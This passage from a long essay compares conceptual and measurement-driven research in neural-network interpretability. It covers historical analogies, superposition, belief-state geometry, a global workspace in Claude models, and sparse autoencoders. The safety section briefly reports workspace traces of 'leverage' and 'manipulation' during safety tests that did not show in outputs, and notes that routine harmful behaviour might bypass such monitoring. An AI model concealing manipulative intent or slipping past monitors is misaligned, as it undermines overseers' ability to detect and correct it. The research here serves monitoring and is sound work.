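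A different measurement did help. Whewell's *Inductive Epoch of Newton* describes how Newton, wondering whether ordinary gravity reaches the Moon, went from asking "why not?" to asking "if so, what then?" The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so gravity there should be 60 × 60, or 3,600, times weaker. When Newton first did the calculation in the 1660s, he got more than 4,000 because his figure for the size of the Earth was too small. French surveyors later measured the Earth more accurately to make better maps, and the numbers agreed.

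Even then Newton had to assume that equal effects have the same cause. He claimed to have derived gravity from the phenomena without hypotheses, but the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2013) points out in *Three Criticisms of Newton's Inductive Argument in the Principia* that Newton's rules of reasoning contain assumptions about nature, as Newton himself acknowledged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* notes that his theory remained in dispute for most of the eighteenth century, especially because it gave no mechanism for gravity.

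Kepler's laws were already good enough to predict where a planet would be. Liu makes a similar point about neural networks in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn something closer to Kepler's laws when trained on orbits. This can mislead interpretability researchers who start with a theory in mind. If they searched such a network for Newton's force, they might find nothing and conclude that it had learned no physics.

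### Would more data have made relativity easy?

In the dialogue, Kwa claimed that we could have discovered relativity easily if we had observed gravitational waves, the drift of GPS clocks and the bending of light by distant galaxies, as well as the odd orbit of Mercury. aysja found this hard to believe, because such data might have alerted scientists to an anomaly, but turning an anomaly into a theory is serious work.

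Mercury is a test of this, because astronomers knew about the anomaly in its orbit for more than fifty years. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that the pull of the other planets does not explain a small part of this turning. Later measurements put that part at 43 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute, so the unexplained part takes more than 1,100 years to reach the 8 arcminutes that bothered Kepler.

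In 1846 Le Verrier explained the strange motion of Uranus by assuming that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun. People looked for it for decades and a few thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. A new theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Nobody could tell from either anomaly alone whether it required a new planet or a new theory.

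Einstein started his theory of gravity from a thought he had in 1907, that a falling person does not feel their own weight. He used Mercury to check it. A draft from 1913 gave only 18 arcseconds a century, and he later listed this failure among his reasons for giving the draft up. The final theory of 1915 predicts that the ellipse turns by this angle on every orbit, in radians:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

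*G* is the strength of gravity, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is Mercury's average distance from the Sun, and *e* is how elongated its orbit is. The result is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds per century.

GPS clocks are a harder case to judge. They gain about 45 microseconds a day because gravity is weaker at their height, and lose about 7 because they move fast. Engineers who had never heard of relativity would certainly have noticed the net gain of 38 microseconds, since light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time. But the obvious fix would have been to slow the clocks by a fixed amount without looking for the cause. With satellites at many heights, someone might have found a formula for the pattern, in which clocks lose time below about 3,200 kilometres and gain it above, but they would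 still have had no explanation for it.

Physics had been in roughly that position before 1905, and this is why Kwa conceded the point. He had thought that the hard part of special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, was finding the Lorentz transformations, which GPS data would have made obvious. These are equations for converting one observer's measurements of place and time into another's. The one for time is

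t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is how fast the second observer is moving. But the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz worked the equations out between 1892 and 1904, and he still didn't have the theory. For Lorentz, t′ was a mathematical aid, and there was one true time underneath. Einstein took t′ to be simply what the moving observer's clock shows. Kwa added that some of his imagined data depend on the theory anyway, because without relativity nobody would have built gravitational wave detectors.

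He may have conceded slightly too much. Einstein's paper came only a year after Lorentz finished the equations, and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had also come close. Because the new idea followed the equations so quickly, earlier data might well have led to the theory sooner, though there is no support for the word "easily".

### Faraday's notebooks and Darwin's finches

Soares uses electromagnetism as one of his historical examples of deconfusion. In the MIRI strategy update, he describes how Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of effects, guided by an intuition he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. In his account, James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the intuition in three lines. Maxwell actually published twenty equations in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside condensed them into the familiar four in the 1880s. Maxwell also relied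 on comparing two measurements to conclude that light is an electromagnetic wave. Electrical experiments gave a wave speed of about 311,000 kilometres a second, and the best figure he had for light was about 315,000.

The example shows how valuable a good formulation can be, but Maxwell could draw on some thirty years of experiments by an unusually gifted observer. Kwa's team at MIRI was trying to clear up confusions about minds that nobody had built yet, and had no comparable experimental record.

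aysja's example is the steam engine, which people built before they had thermodynamics. Early engines were ad hoc and messy, aysja wrote, because nobody really understood which variables produced the work. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the limit depends on the temperatures between which the engine works, whatever fluid it uses. In modern terms, an engine with steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C (423 and 313 degrees above absolute zero) can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26%, of its heat into work. Engineers who hoped to beat steam with some better vapour could stop looking.

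But Cornish mining engineers improved their steam engines without Carnot's theory. From 1811 they published monthly tables of how much water each engine pumped per bushel of coal, so everyone could see which designs worked, and the average amount roughly tripled by the 1840s. Tabulating worked because the engineers had a number that measured exactly what they wanted, whereas interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of how well they understand a network.

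aysja also described natural history before Darwin as compendiums of people reporting that they saw this animal or that rock here. Darwin's own collecting is a good illustration of the problem. In the Galápagos he mostly failed to note which island his finches came from, because he had no reason to think it mattered. After the ornithologist John Gould told him in 1837 that they were separate but closely related species, he had to rely on shipmates who had labelled theirs. The catalogue was useful, but Darwin's part of it lacked the column he needed.

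Still, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who came up with natural selection independently, were both collectors. Wallace had spent years gathering specimens in the Amazon and south-east Asia when he reached the idea in 1858. Both men said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had prompted it. Many other people had read Malthus without thinking of natural selection, so it probably helped to have handled thousands of slightly different beetles and birds.

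### Is machine learning alchemy?

Machine learning researchers have argued over the same history. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a prize at the field's main conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked, since alchemists gave us metallurgy, dyes and glass-making, but added that they also believed they could turn lead into gold. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

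Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, answered the next day that Rahimi was wrong and that his attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the theory was lacking, even though the networks worked. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics.

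LeCun was right about the steam engine and about what is lost by waiting for theory. But his list leaves out inventions that grew out of theory. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s to test Maxwell's theory, and the radio industry came afterwards. The telescope is a weak example for LeCun because Kepler published an explanation of it, along with a better design, within about two years of astronomers starting to use it.

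Rahimi wanted simple experiments as well as simple theorems, not a pause to theorise. One of his targets was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Engineers used it because it worked, and the standard explanation was that it keeps the inputs to each layer from shifting around too much. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by adding noise after the rescaling, so that the inputs shifted more than before. The networks still trained about as well. This fairly simple experiment suggested that the explanation was wrong, even though the technique worked.

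The disagreement matters more for AI safety than for AI capability. As Kwa wrote in his reply to aysja, engineering alone might be enough to build very capable AI, but we would still need theory to align it.

### What can such analogies prove?

Kepler found his third law by searching a table of numbers, so real laws can be found that way. Decades passed before anyone could explain the law, so a good regularity doesn't always lead promptly to a theory. But one case isn't enough to answer Kwa's question about where the next unit of effort should go. For that, we would need to know how often each kind of work succeeds and how much effort it takes.

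We can't tell from famous discoveries which route works better, because we rarely hear about the failures. Many astronomers before Kepler, for example, surely found harmonies in the heavens that nobody remembers. Suppose 2,000 people start from concepts and 20 of them make a great discovery, while 200 start from measurement and 10 do. A historian who knows only the discoveries would count twice as many from concepts, although the people who started from measurement succeeded five times as often (5% against 1%).

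We also don't know what would have happened otherwise. Panchekha points out in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* that you can't test this by asking an AI model to rediscover a famous theory, because it has already seen the answer in training. He therefore disguised the problem. He simulated thirty years of daily observations of a sun, a Mars and a pole star, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes the model had considered a combination of two circles, which amounts to a Sun-centred system, but it never got to ellipses for Mars. It had more and cleaner data than Kepler, but Kepler knew that he was looking at planets. This was one attempt with one model, and Panchekha suspects he made the task too hard by hiding that the positions were on a sphere.

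*Review of: "Kepler: The Pioneer of Data Science and AI"* (Hey, 2025) mentions other systems that succeeded, including one that recovered Kepler's third law and another that confirmed the elliptical orbit of Mars. But a program that searches for the third law starts with the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, and a good part of Kepler's achievement was thinking to relate the two.

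The cases are also hard to sort, because almost anyone can make them support the route they prefer by choosing where to start the story. Tycho measured partly to test a theory, Faraday experimented to follow up an intuition, and Darwin collected observations for years before he had his idea.

A fairer historical test would start with projects instead of discoveries. You could take every grant that a funder awarded in one field in, say, 1990, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to rate how much of each proposal was conceptual work and how much was measurement. Other people would then rate the results, including failures, and divide each rating by the size of the grant. This would be much better than comparing anecdotes, though the better researchers might still have preferred one kind of work, which would skew the comparison.

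In interpretability, you could compare the two routes with an experiment. Engineers would build several dozen networks whose workings they know, as Jonas and Kording knew their chip. They would randomly assign researchers to teams with equal budgets. Some teams would start by working on concepts, and others by recording and cataloguing. Each team would then predict what happens when someone changes part of a network or gives it a new kind of input.

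The experiment would probably be unfair to deconfusion. A few months is short compared with the 54 years between Kepler's third law and Huygens's formula. Engineers can also only build in mechanisms they already understand, so no team would need a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

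## What has conceptual work achieved in interpretability?

Superposition is the best example of what conceptual work has achieved in interpretability. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and it changed what researchers look for in activations they could already record.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the 2010s, researchers studying image networks found neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. They also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in language models, so anyone cataloguing neurons had trouble labelling most of them.

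Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how such neurons could arise. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features, x, into fewer numbers and then recover it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights that gives each feature an arrow in the smaller space, and Wx adds up the arrows of the active features. Multiplying by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far that sum points along each feature's arrow. The bias b is a fixed number for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

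With five features and only two dimensions, you might expect the network to keep two features and drop three. It does this when the features are active most of the time. When they are rarely active, it keeps all five and arranges their arrows in a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Give every arrow a length of 1 and turn on feature 1 alone. Before the bias and ReLU, the five outputs are the cosines of the angles between the arrows:

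- feature 1: 1
- features 2 and 5, its neighbours: cos 72° = 0.309
- features 3 and 4: cos 144° = −0.809

ReLU removes the negative values. Features 2 and 5 are off but still have outputs of 0.309. This is interference, and a bias of −0.309 removes it. The bias also reduces feature 1 to 0.691, but the network can correct this by making the arrows about 20% longer and the bias more negative to match.

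The arrangement fails when two non-adjacent features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, and the bias pushes both below zero, so their outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.618 and ends up at 0.309 although it is inactive. If features are active independently of each other, two or more coincide on only 2.3% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, compared with 81% when each is active half the time.

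Two features in one dimension are simple enough to calculate when sharing is worthwhile. The network can point their arrows in opposite directions, so that it stores x − y and outputs max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). (These are the two neurons of the six-weight network that calculates how far apart its inputs are.) It recovers both features perfectly unless both are active. Suppose each is active with probability *p*, takes a random value between 0 and 1 when active, and matters equally. The average squared errors are:

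- sharing the dimension, with no bias: p²/3
- storing x and always guessing the average for y: p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower error than dropping a feature when *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the errors are 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping. Elhage and colleagues did this kind of calculation for features of different rarity and importance, then trained ten networks at each setting. The trained networks also switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other.

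### From neurons to directions

If the pentagon's two dimensions were neurons, each would respond to a mixture of features. Nobody could find the features by labelling the neurons one at a time, however many inputs they tried. After 2022 many researchers looked instead for directions (particular combinations of neurons), often with sparse autoencoders. They could record the same activations as before and only had to analyse them differently, which is how aysja thought concepts help.

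The work also explains why a list of a neuron's strongest activations can mislead. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 100 features and 40 neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. A list of the top twenty inputs for such a neuron would miss the features with smaller weights, as in the example of Paris and the trains.

But researchers had to look at many neurons to learn that mixed ones were common, and this observation prompted the concept of superposition. Neuroscientists had seen mixed neurons in brains by about 1998. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* dates the first report of them in deep networks to 2016, along with what may be the first written version of the superposition hypothesis. The 2022 work expressed the hypothesis as a network that anyone could train and check.

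The history fits Kwa's two steps for deconfusion rather well. The intuition that a network can hold only as many features as it has dimensions conflicted with the intuition that language models seem to know about far more things than that. Mathematics and a small program resolved the conflict. Kwa's team at MIRI had no such program for most of its problems.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from their toy networks to large language models, but they thought the geometry, such as features forming pentagons, was quite possibly peculiar to the toy networks. They also offered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any. The one they had in mind was roughly a property that a large enough network would represent with its own neuron, which is hard to check with only the smaller network.

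### A fractal calculated in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite order, calculating what a trained transformer's activations should look like before examining them.

Their theory comes from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Imagine that a hidden machine with several states writes the training text. To predict the text well, you have to know how the machine works, and you also have to infer which state it is in from what it has written so far. An ideal predictor keeps a list of probabilities, η, with one entry for each state, and updates it after every token x:

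η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

For each pair of states, the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the machine, starting in the first, writes x and moves to the second. Dividing the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by their sum, ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**, makes them add up to 1.

One of their machines writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose you start with no idea where in the cycle it is:

- If you read 0 and then 1, you can be sure that the random digit is next.
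- If you read 1 and then 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next.

Either way, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two beliefs differ about the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. The theory suggests that a network will keep this distinction even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

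When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from this process and recorded the 64 numbers that its last layer produced at each position. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of those numbers that best matched the calculated beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief was paired with which input.

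A second process generates two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. This time the pattern was missing from the last layer, but it appeared when the researchers combined activations from all layers. Distances between the beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

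This is good evidence for starting from a concept. Without the theory, somebody browsing the activations would have had little reason to combine every layer and look for 36 clusters. The theory did not predict which layers would hold the pattern, but it explains why the last layer could lose it, since that layer only has to produce the next token. The regression shows that the information is in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

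In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues adjusted the theory's equations to account for the limits of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. This let them predict details of the attention patterns and weights as well as the geometry. Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai also tested the theory on processes that no hidden machine with finitely many ordinary states can reproduce, but that the mathematics of quantum theory can describe compactly. They found the predicted geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks, which have a different design.

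In all these tests, the researchers chose the process that generated the text. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, so nobody can yet calculate the corresponding shape for a commercial language model.

### A workspace borrowed from neuroscience

People have also applied other concepts to commercial models, including global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and outside awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who adjusts their posture without noticing but can also deliberately plan to go shopping.

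In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later in the text. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gave them one direction per token at every layer. The directions that are strongest at a given moment form a short list of words the model is ready to use.

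When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the list at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

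Other experiments tested whether these directions matter more for flexible tasks than for routine ones, as the theory suggests. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

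The researchers also split the activation pattern for a concept into two parts. The part along these directions held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part did so in 5%. This is hard to explain if the directions are just a convenient way to describe the activations.

It is less clear how much the neuroscience concept of a global workspace contributed. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar expectation without it (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). He reasons that a network calculating (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and that it makes sense to use a form many later steps can read. Nanda agrees that the workspace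 hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the results are known.

He also reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. For those prompts, a simpler explanation may be enough, such as a general "Frenchness" that the network uses for both France and Paris.

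The theory did lead to at least one further test. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop it, commented on the work in progress and asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden switch by which a faint stimulus in the brain either enters the workspace fully or fades away. After their first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added an analysis in which they fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had not proposed this exact experiment, but they knew from the theory what kind of result to ask for.

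The resemblance to a brain is limited. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules, and information moves through the model's layers in one direction, without the loops that sustain a thought in the brain. Their method can identify only concepts that can be expressed in a single token.

### When several explanations fit

Even with complete data and a sensible concept, researchers can be left with several explanations. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied how common this is by training small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. The team tried the two usual strategies. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When they started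 from an algorithm and looked for where the network carries it out, several algorithms fitted the network, and one algorithm fitted in several places.

You can see how this happens in a network built by hand. Let x and y be 0 or 1. Both of these pairs of neurons calculate XOR:

- pair A: max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), or "one without the other"
- pair B: max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1), or "at least one, but not both"

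A single network could contain all four neurons, average the results of the two pairs, and count anything above 0.25 as "true". If you remove either pair, the other still gives the right answer on all four inputs. Two researchers looking for the smallest working circuit may therefore disagree, with one finding A and the other B. In this case a better question resolves the disagreement, because researchers who look for every working circuit will find both.

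In pair A, the last step could be addition or a logical "or". These give the same result unless both neurons are active, which never happens. Forcing both neurons to 1 gives 2, which favours addition. But you would still have to decide whether an explanation should cover a case that no input can produce, and recording more activations wouldn't help you decide.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if others would do so equally well, or set the stricter criteria needed to identify a unique one. The first option may be enough for an engineer, but it is riskier for safety, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input may make different predictions on the next one.

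In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues found a more drastic problem with a method called causal abstraction. A researcher using this method first proposes an algorithm that the network might be following. For example, to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the network might find the name that appears twice and then choose the other one. The researcher then looks for a mapping between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations. To test the mapping, they run the network on two sentences, replace the activations that supposedly hold the result of one step in the first run with those from the second, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

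Most researchers allow only linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require mappings to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also found mappings that passed the transplant test 100% of the time on the names task in language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

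Even a random network produces different activations for different sentences, so the activations work roughly like serial numbers. A flexible enough mapping can use them to identify the sentence, work out what the algorithm would do, and insert whatever activation makes the later layers give that answer. The mapping performs the computation, much as the trained connection did for the simulated worm that walked like a fly.

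Requiring a linear mapping makes the test meaningful again, but only if networks store the relevant features as directions, an assumption that superposition research also relies on. A researcher can also try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, and should distrust the method if it succeeds there too. Both remedies require thinking about what a mapping should be allowed to do. On this point a proof supports aysja's side, which is stronger support than the historical analogies could provide.

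### Does the field have a paradigm?

These problems have contributed to a dispute over whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic, in Kuhn's sense. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it never was, because it inherited a paradigm from neuroscience. He says it has since gone through two "waves". In the first, from about 2012, researchers showed that networks contain recognisable structure, mostly by studying neurons. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things caused a crisis, and the second wave began in about 2022 with the idea of superposition and the search for directions.

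Sharkey thinks the second wave is now in a crisis of its own. He lists several problems that researchers have not solved within it:

- There is no satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and it is unclear where one ends and the next begins.
- Nobody has explained why features have the particular geometric arrangements they do.
- It is unclear what it means for one representation to be spread over several layers.

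Sharkey's tentative remedy is to split up the weights instead of the activations. The parts have to add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, you should be able to remove it without changing the output on text that doesn't use that fact. A feature would then be whatever property of the input causes a particular part to be used. Sharkey says these are early ideas and not yet a third wave.

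Several readers were unconvinced. One replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's case and found that it worked about as well, which suggests that the new definition of a feature doesn't depend on splitting the weights. Another asked what happens if you can explain many small parts but not one large one. Requiring the parts to add up ensures that nothing is missing, but it doesn't make the large part understandable. A third complained that the field ignores older research on explainable machine learning, where many of the same difficulties had already come up.

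Much of the argument over whether interpretability is "pre-paradigmatic" is about what the word means. Sharkey accepts that the field could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if you see it as a branch of machine learning, and his critics mostly mean that it has no *good* paradigm. Sharkey also doubts that the answer should much affect what anyone does. He once thought that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount. His list of unsolved problems matters more, because both sides can accept it.

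Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi approached the foundations from another side in 2025, by asking what counts as an explanation. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations with four properties. An explanation should be about the network itself and not only its outputs, describe something really in the network, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. This rules out a plausible story about why a model gave an answer if nothing in the story corresponds to a part of the model. (The programme also needs people to be able to understand such explanations, which they conjecture under the name explanatory optimism.)

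Pairs A and B both meet all four conditions, so the definition cannot be used to choose between them. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore compare the qualities that philosophers of science value in explanations, such as simplicity and the ability to unify different facts. They single out compact proofs as a promising approach, in which researchers prove something about a network's behaviour and treat a shorter proof as a sign of better understanding.

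If the network that calculates the distance between two numbers, x and y, takes only whole numbers from 0 to 99, someone who doesn't understand it can prove that it works by running all 10,000 pairs. Understanding it reduces the proof to two cases, because one neuron is zero when x is at least y and the other is zero when x is less than y. Interpretability has no agreed measure of understanding, and the length of such a proof comes closer to one than most proposals do. But researchers have produced these shorter proofs mainly for very small networks, and it is doubtful that the method will work for a large language model.

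### Towards a mechanics of learning

Some theorists are more hopeful than Liu that AI is ready for a broader theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that pieces of a theory are already emerging and that it will be a mechanics of the learning process. Its evidence includes a growing number of simplified cases that people can solve exactly. Theorists have also learned about real networks by studying imaginary ones that are infinitely wide or deep.

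One solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no ReLU. In the smallest version, two weights *a* and *b* act one after the other, so the output is abx, and the right answer is sx. Start both weights at the same tiny value and let training adjust them gradually. If u = ab, then for a standard choice of error and scale

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while *u* is tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from 0.001, *u* reaches half of *s* in about 3.5 units of time when *s* is 1, and 6.2 when *s* is 0.5. A larger linear network with suitable starting weights learns each pattern in the data along a similar curve of its own, so it learns the strongest patterns first.

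Elhage and colleagues used this theory directly, adapting an equation from Andrew Saxe's work on linear networks. The equation describes a network that gains by representing more features and loses through interference between them. In a linear network, the loss always outweighs the gain once there are more features than dimensions, so superposition never helps. They concluded that ReLU was essential to superposition, a good example of one piece of theory making the next one easier.

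Still, a theory of this sort explains how networks learn in general. It can predict that a network will learn a strong pattern before a weak one, but not which neurons in GPT-2 small will store them. The claim that the pieces will fit together is a forecast, and interpretability researchers can't yet base their plans on it.

### What is still missing?

None of the successes so far came from the kind of work that Kwa's team did in its year at MIRI. The people who developed superposition, belief-state geometry and the workspace could all test their ideas on trained networks, and they usually got an answer within one project. Their record supports investing in concepts that somebody can soon check, but it provides much less evidence about deconfusion that has to go on for years before anyone can test it on a real system.

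Researchers have studied features for a decade but still don't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues had a reason to leave the question open, since a premature definition can lead researchers to look for the wrong thing. But without an agreed definition, two teams that count the features in a model may be counting different things.

Conceptual work also hasn't produced a theory that predicts a large model's features from ordinary training text before anyone examines the model. Belief-state theory makes such predictions for text generated by a machine with a handful of known states. For all other text, researchers train the model first and then try to find out what it learned.

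The largest gap is in safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers would one day list every feature in a network and so rule out whole classes of harmful behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to test for. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in the workspace during safety tests, sometimes when the output gave no sign of them, and they recommend their method for monitoring. But they do not claim it is enough, because routine processing can bypass the workspace, and harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass it too.

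## What has measurement at scale found in neural networks?

Several laboratories have tried to write a first draft of the list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. There were too many activations for people to read, so the laboratories had language models describe the features. The lists now contain tens of millions of features, but it is still unclear whether these are the units the networks compute with. Other researchers took the much simpler approach of measuring model error across hundreds of training runs, and found one of the most useful regularities in machine learning.

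### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL is a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion weights. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe each of its 307,200 neurons in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description, such as "references to Paris".
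2. GPT-4 then gets the description without the activations and guesses how active the neuron is on each token of some passages.
3. A program scores the description by how closely the guesses correlate with the real activations.

OpenAI's announcement reports that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

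Even a description with a high score can miss some of what activates a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, where the third word is "Paris" and the fifth is "train". GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the description "references to Paris". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97, although the description leaves out trains.

The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not how it affects the rest of the network. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

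*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether a neuron is active on all the texts that mention the concept in its description and on no others. It also tested whether the model uses the neuron to handle that concept. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

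More passages would not have fixed this, because so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Later catalogues therefore describe directions instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It contains a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has activations. For one token, let x be the list of activations at some layer. The autoencoder handles it as follows:

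1. Encode. Calculate a score for every dictionary entry, xW₁ + b₁, where W₁ and b₁ are learned weights.
2. Enforce sparsity. Set most of the scores to zero. One design removes every score below a learned threshold, and another, called TopK, keeps only the k largest. Call the result z.
3. Reconstruct. Multiply each entry's direction by its score and add them up, which gives x̂ = zW₂ + b₂. The rows of W₂ are the dictionary.

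Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero scores in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every entry used, with weight λ. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of entries in advance. After training, a language model reads the passages on which each entry is most active and writes a label for it, much as GPT-4 did for neurons.

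The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is a good test case. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, and its arrow points along the first axis. The two activations are then 2 and 0. If the dictionary contains the five arrows, the scores are 2 for feature 1, 0.62 for each of its neighbours, and −1.62 for the other two. A threshold of 1 removes all but the first score, and multiplying arrow 1 by 2 gives back 2 and 0 exactly.

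If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each scores 1.31. The two correct entries pass the threshold, but the reconstruction is 31% too large. Some error of this kind is normal.

The arithmetic in this example is easy because the arrows are given. In a real model they aren't, and researchers hope that training will find the network's own features, because those allow the most accurate reconstruction with the fewest entries.

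### The public collections

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic published dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One entry was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. A few weeks later, OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. Outsiders could not experiment on either model because neither company released the weights.

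Later that summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope to everyone. Tom Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million entries in total, many of which probably overlap. They saved about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

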